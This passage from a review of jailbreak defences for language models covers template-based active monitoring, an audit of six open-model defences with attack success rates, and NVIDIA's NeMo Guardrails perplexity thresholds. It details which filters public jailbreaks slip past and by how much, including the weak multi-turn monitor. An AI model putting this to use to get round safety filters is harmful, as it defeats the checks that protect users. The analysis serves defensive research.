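| Llama 3B, only a small classifier trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Retraining the small classifier on its own labels made it slightly worse, while retraining it on human labels made it the best of the three. An operator who uses fixed embeddings may therefore need people to label at least some new prompts. However, the researchers ran the two smaller set-ups only once, so a difference of one percentage point could be due to chance.

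The simulation probably understates the effects of ageing, because it draws on only 76 templates and all its attacks are single prompts by people who aren't trying to avoid the detector. When Piet and colleagues tested kinds of attack absent from the data, the weekly detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that had produced harmful answers.

For such cases, they propose a second detector, active monitoring, which examines what a template does instead of what it resembles. When a response looks harmful, a language model separates the prompt's template from its question. The system then tries the template on ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the template counts as a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 51% of the same AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts.

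On the main data, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. It takes far more computation than a similarity comparison because each suspected template requires ten more model responses. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it mainly to find new attacks for human analysts, who could add them to the other detector's training data.

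### An audit of six defences

Pratap and colleagues audited defences for language models that people run on their own machines, where no provider checks the traffic. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord, GitHub and academic papers, and added some of their own. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens. They tested six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records.

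The assumption behind each defence was identified before the results were inspected, along with a prediction of what would happen if public jailbreaks violated it. For example, Erase-and-Check deletes increasing amounts of text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. It relies on the attack being a harmful question followed by a removable ending. If the attack runs through the whole prompt, deleting more text shouldn't help. As predicted, raising the deletion limit from 10% of the prompt to 30% or 50% made no difference, and the attack success rate stayed at 13.16%.

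The table shows attack success rates for the single-turn prompts. Without a defence, only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 answered any of them.

| Defence | What it does | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks the rest | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
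| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times without changing its meaning and takes a vote | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

The other four models, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-r1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6, refused all 100 prompts even without a filter. For single-turn attacks, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of defence. The prompts were public, so the developers may have trained these models to refuse similar ones, and private prompts could be more successful.

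The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. The records cover the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds, so they are not independent tests. With no detections among 100 prompts, the filter's true recall on similar prompts could still be as high as about 3%, but even that is far too low to be useful. The lack of detections agrees with Alon and Kamfonas's result for human-written jailbreaks.

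Small differences in the table are hard to interpret. The perplexity filter detected no prompts, so it shouldn't change the success rate, yet Phi-4's rate is 24% without a defence and 11% with the filter. The paper mentions that a separate token-ratio rule filtered 803 records, but doesn't explain how this fits with zero detections. Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it shouldn't help an attack, but the success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from 0% to 11% with it. These differences may come from random variation in the models' answers, the automated judge, or some unreported difference between the runs.

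The Semantic Smoothing result is similarly uncertain. Its average of 16.0% comes from 192 successes in 1,200 conversations, compared with 80 in 600 without a defence. If the conversations were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The result is good evidence that rewriting didn't help much, but the increase is too uncertain to show that it made the models less safe.

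When an attack still works after a faithful paraphrase, its effect must depend largely on its meaning. The paraphrase should also have nearly the same embedding as the original, so a similarity filter with a bank of known attacks could detect reworded copies of stored prompts. The filter would still have to distinguish those copies from harmless role-play.

### The conversation monitor

The audit's sixth defence was a monitor for attacks that spread a request over four turns. It added up evidence of harm across turns and raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold. The auditors ran 6,000 conversations, and 2,526 ended in a successful attack.

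| Outcome of the conversation | Number | Alarms | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 2,526 | 306 | 12.1% |
| Attack did not succeed | 3,474 | 523 | 15.1% |

The monitor was slightly less likely to flag a conversation when an attack succeeded than when it failed. Flagging 15% of conversations at random would have caught more of the successful attacks.

The 15.1% that Pratap and colleagues call a false positive rate doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt an ordinary user. The auditors count all 6,000 conversations when they calculate the attack success rate, so the 3,474 conversations appear to be failed attacks, and an alarm during a failed attack may be correct.

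The monitor uses a method from earlier work, which reported a 93% defence success rate on its own benchmark. That work didn't specify how to combine evidence from several turns, so Pratap and colleagues added a decision rule. Their result tests the method together with that rule, not the original monitor alone. A keyword search scored the turns in half of the records and a language model scored them in the other half. The paper reports only the combined results, so one scorer may have worked much better than the other.

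The four models that had refused all the single-turn prompts were less secure in multi-turn conversations. The attack success rate was 5% on OLMo-3.1, 21% on Gemma 4, 35% on Qwen 3.6 and 76% on DeepSeek-r1. The auditors didn't run the same conversations without the monitor, so its effect on these rates is unknown.

None of the prompts was adapted to a particular defence, so an attacker who knew the defence might succeed more often. The audit didn't test a filter based on embedding similarity, but it recommends embedding-based screening for future work, along with methods that check what a prompt logically implies. The failure of the other defences is a reason to try this, though Shen and colleagues' map suggests it would raise many false alarms on role-play.

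### What developers document

The prompt filters that developers describe use several of these signals. Galinkin and Sablotny report that Vigil, an open-source filter, compares prompts with a database of known attacks, and that this approach is spreading because it resembles methods familiar in computer security.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a software library that adds safety checks to language models, offers two perplexity rules and an embedding-based classifier. The documentation for these checks, *Jailbreak Protection*, gives thresholds and test results for the perplexity rules.

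The first rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. At a perplexity of 20, a prompt with a length of 2,000 scores 100 and is flagged, while one with a length of 200 scores 10 and passes. The rule therefore tends to flag long, fluent prompts. This fits the finding that public jailbreaks are longer than regular prompts, but the rule would also flag many pasted documents.

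On NVIDIA's test data, this rule caught 31.2% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the rule raises about 240 false alarms for each attack it catches. A harmless prompt had the highest score, 3,419. NVIDIA found that many false positives resembled system prompts, and considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering.

The second rule measures the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end separately, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. It applies only to prompts of more than 20 words. NVIDIA reports that it caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flagged 0.04% of harmless ones. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 prompts, so the recall was fixed in advance. The low false positive rate is more informative, but it was measured on a particular set of English data. NVIDIA warns that both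 rules are only for English and will flag significantly more harmless prompts in other languages or in code.

The perplexity rules are also slow without a graphics processor. In the recommended type of set-up, they took an average of about two seconds per prompt without one, compared with 115 milliseconds with one.

The library's third option is a random forest that uses Snowflake's embeddings. NVIDIA's page gives no error rates, threshold or training data for it. Galinkin and Sablotny, who worked at NVIDIA, tested a detector of the same design, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) refers to their detector as NeMoGuard. The released classifier is probably their detector or a close variant. If so, its recall may vary as widely as their detector's, which was 96% on JailbreakHub and 19% on ToxicChat.

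That training data may also contain a labelling error. Galinkin and Sablotny list 15,140 harmless prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, but that is the collection's total, which includes 1,405 jailbreaks and only 13,735 regular prompts. A second source adds at most 640 harmless prompts, for a total of 14,375, yet the training and test collection has 15,505. Unless the researchers used a different version of the data, many jailbreak prompts may have been labelled harmless. This could have taught the classifier to miss some attacks and distorted the error rates on the held-out prompts.

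Anthropic's filters use trained classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system with two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's activations and so adds little computation. The second combines a probe with a separate classifier that judges the user's prompt and the model's response together. A linear probe resembles a simple embedding classifier, but it uses the protected model's activations instead of embeddings from a separate encoder.

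The paper measures refusals on real traffic during the first week after deployment. Some refusals correctly block attacks, but attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so the overall refusal rate is an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate. Using real traffic avoids having to choose harmless test prompts that resemble those of a service's real users. The refusal rate can't show how many attacks got through, so the researchers also had people try to break the system and counted the serious weaknesses they found per thousand queries.
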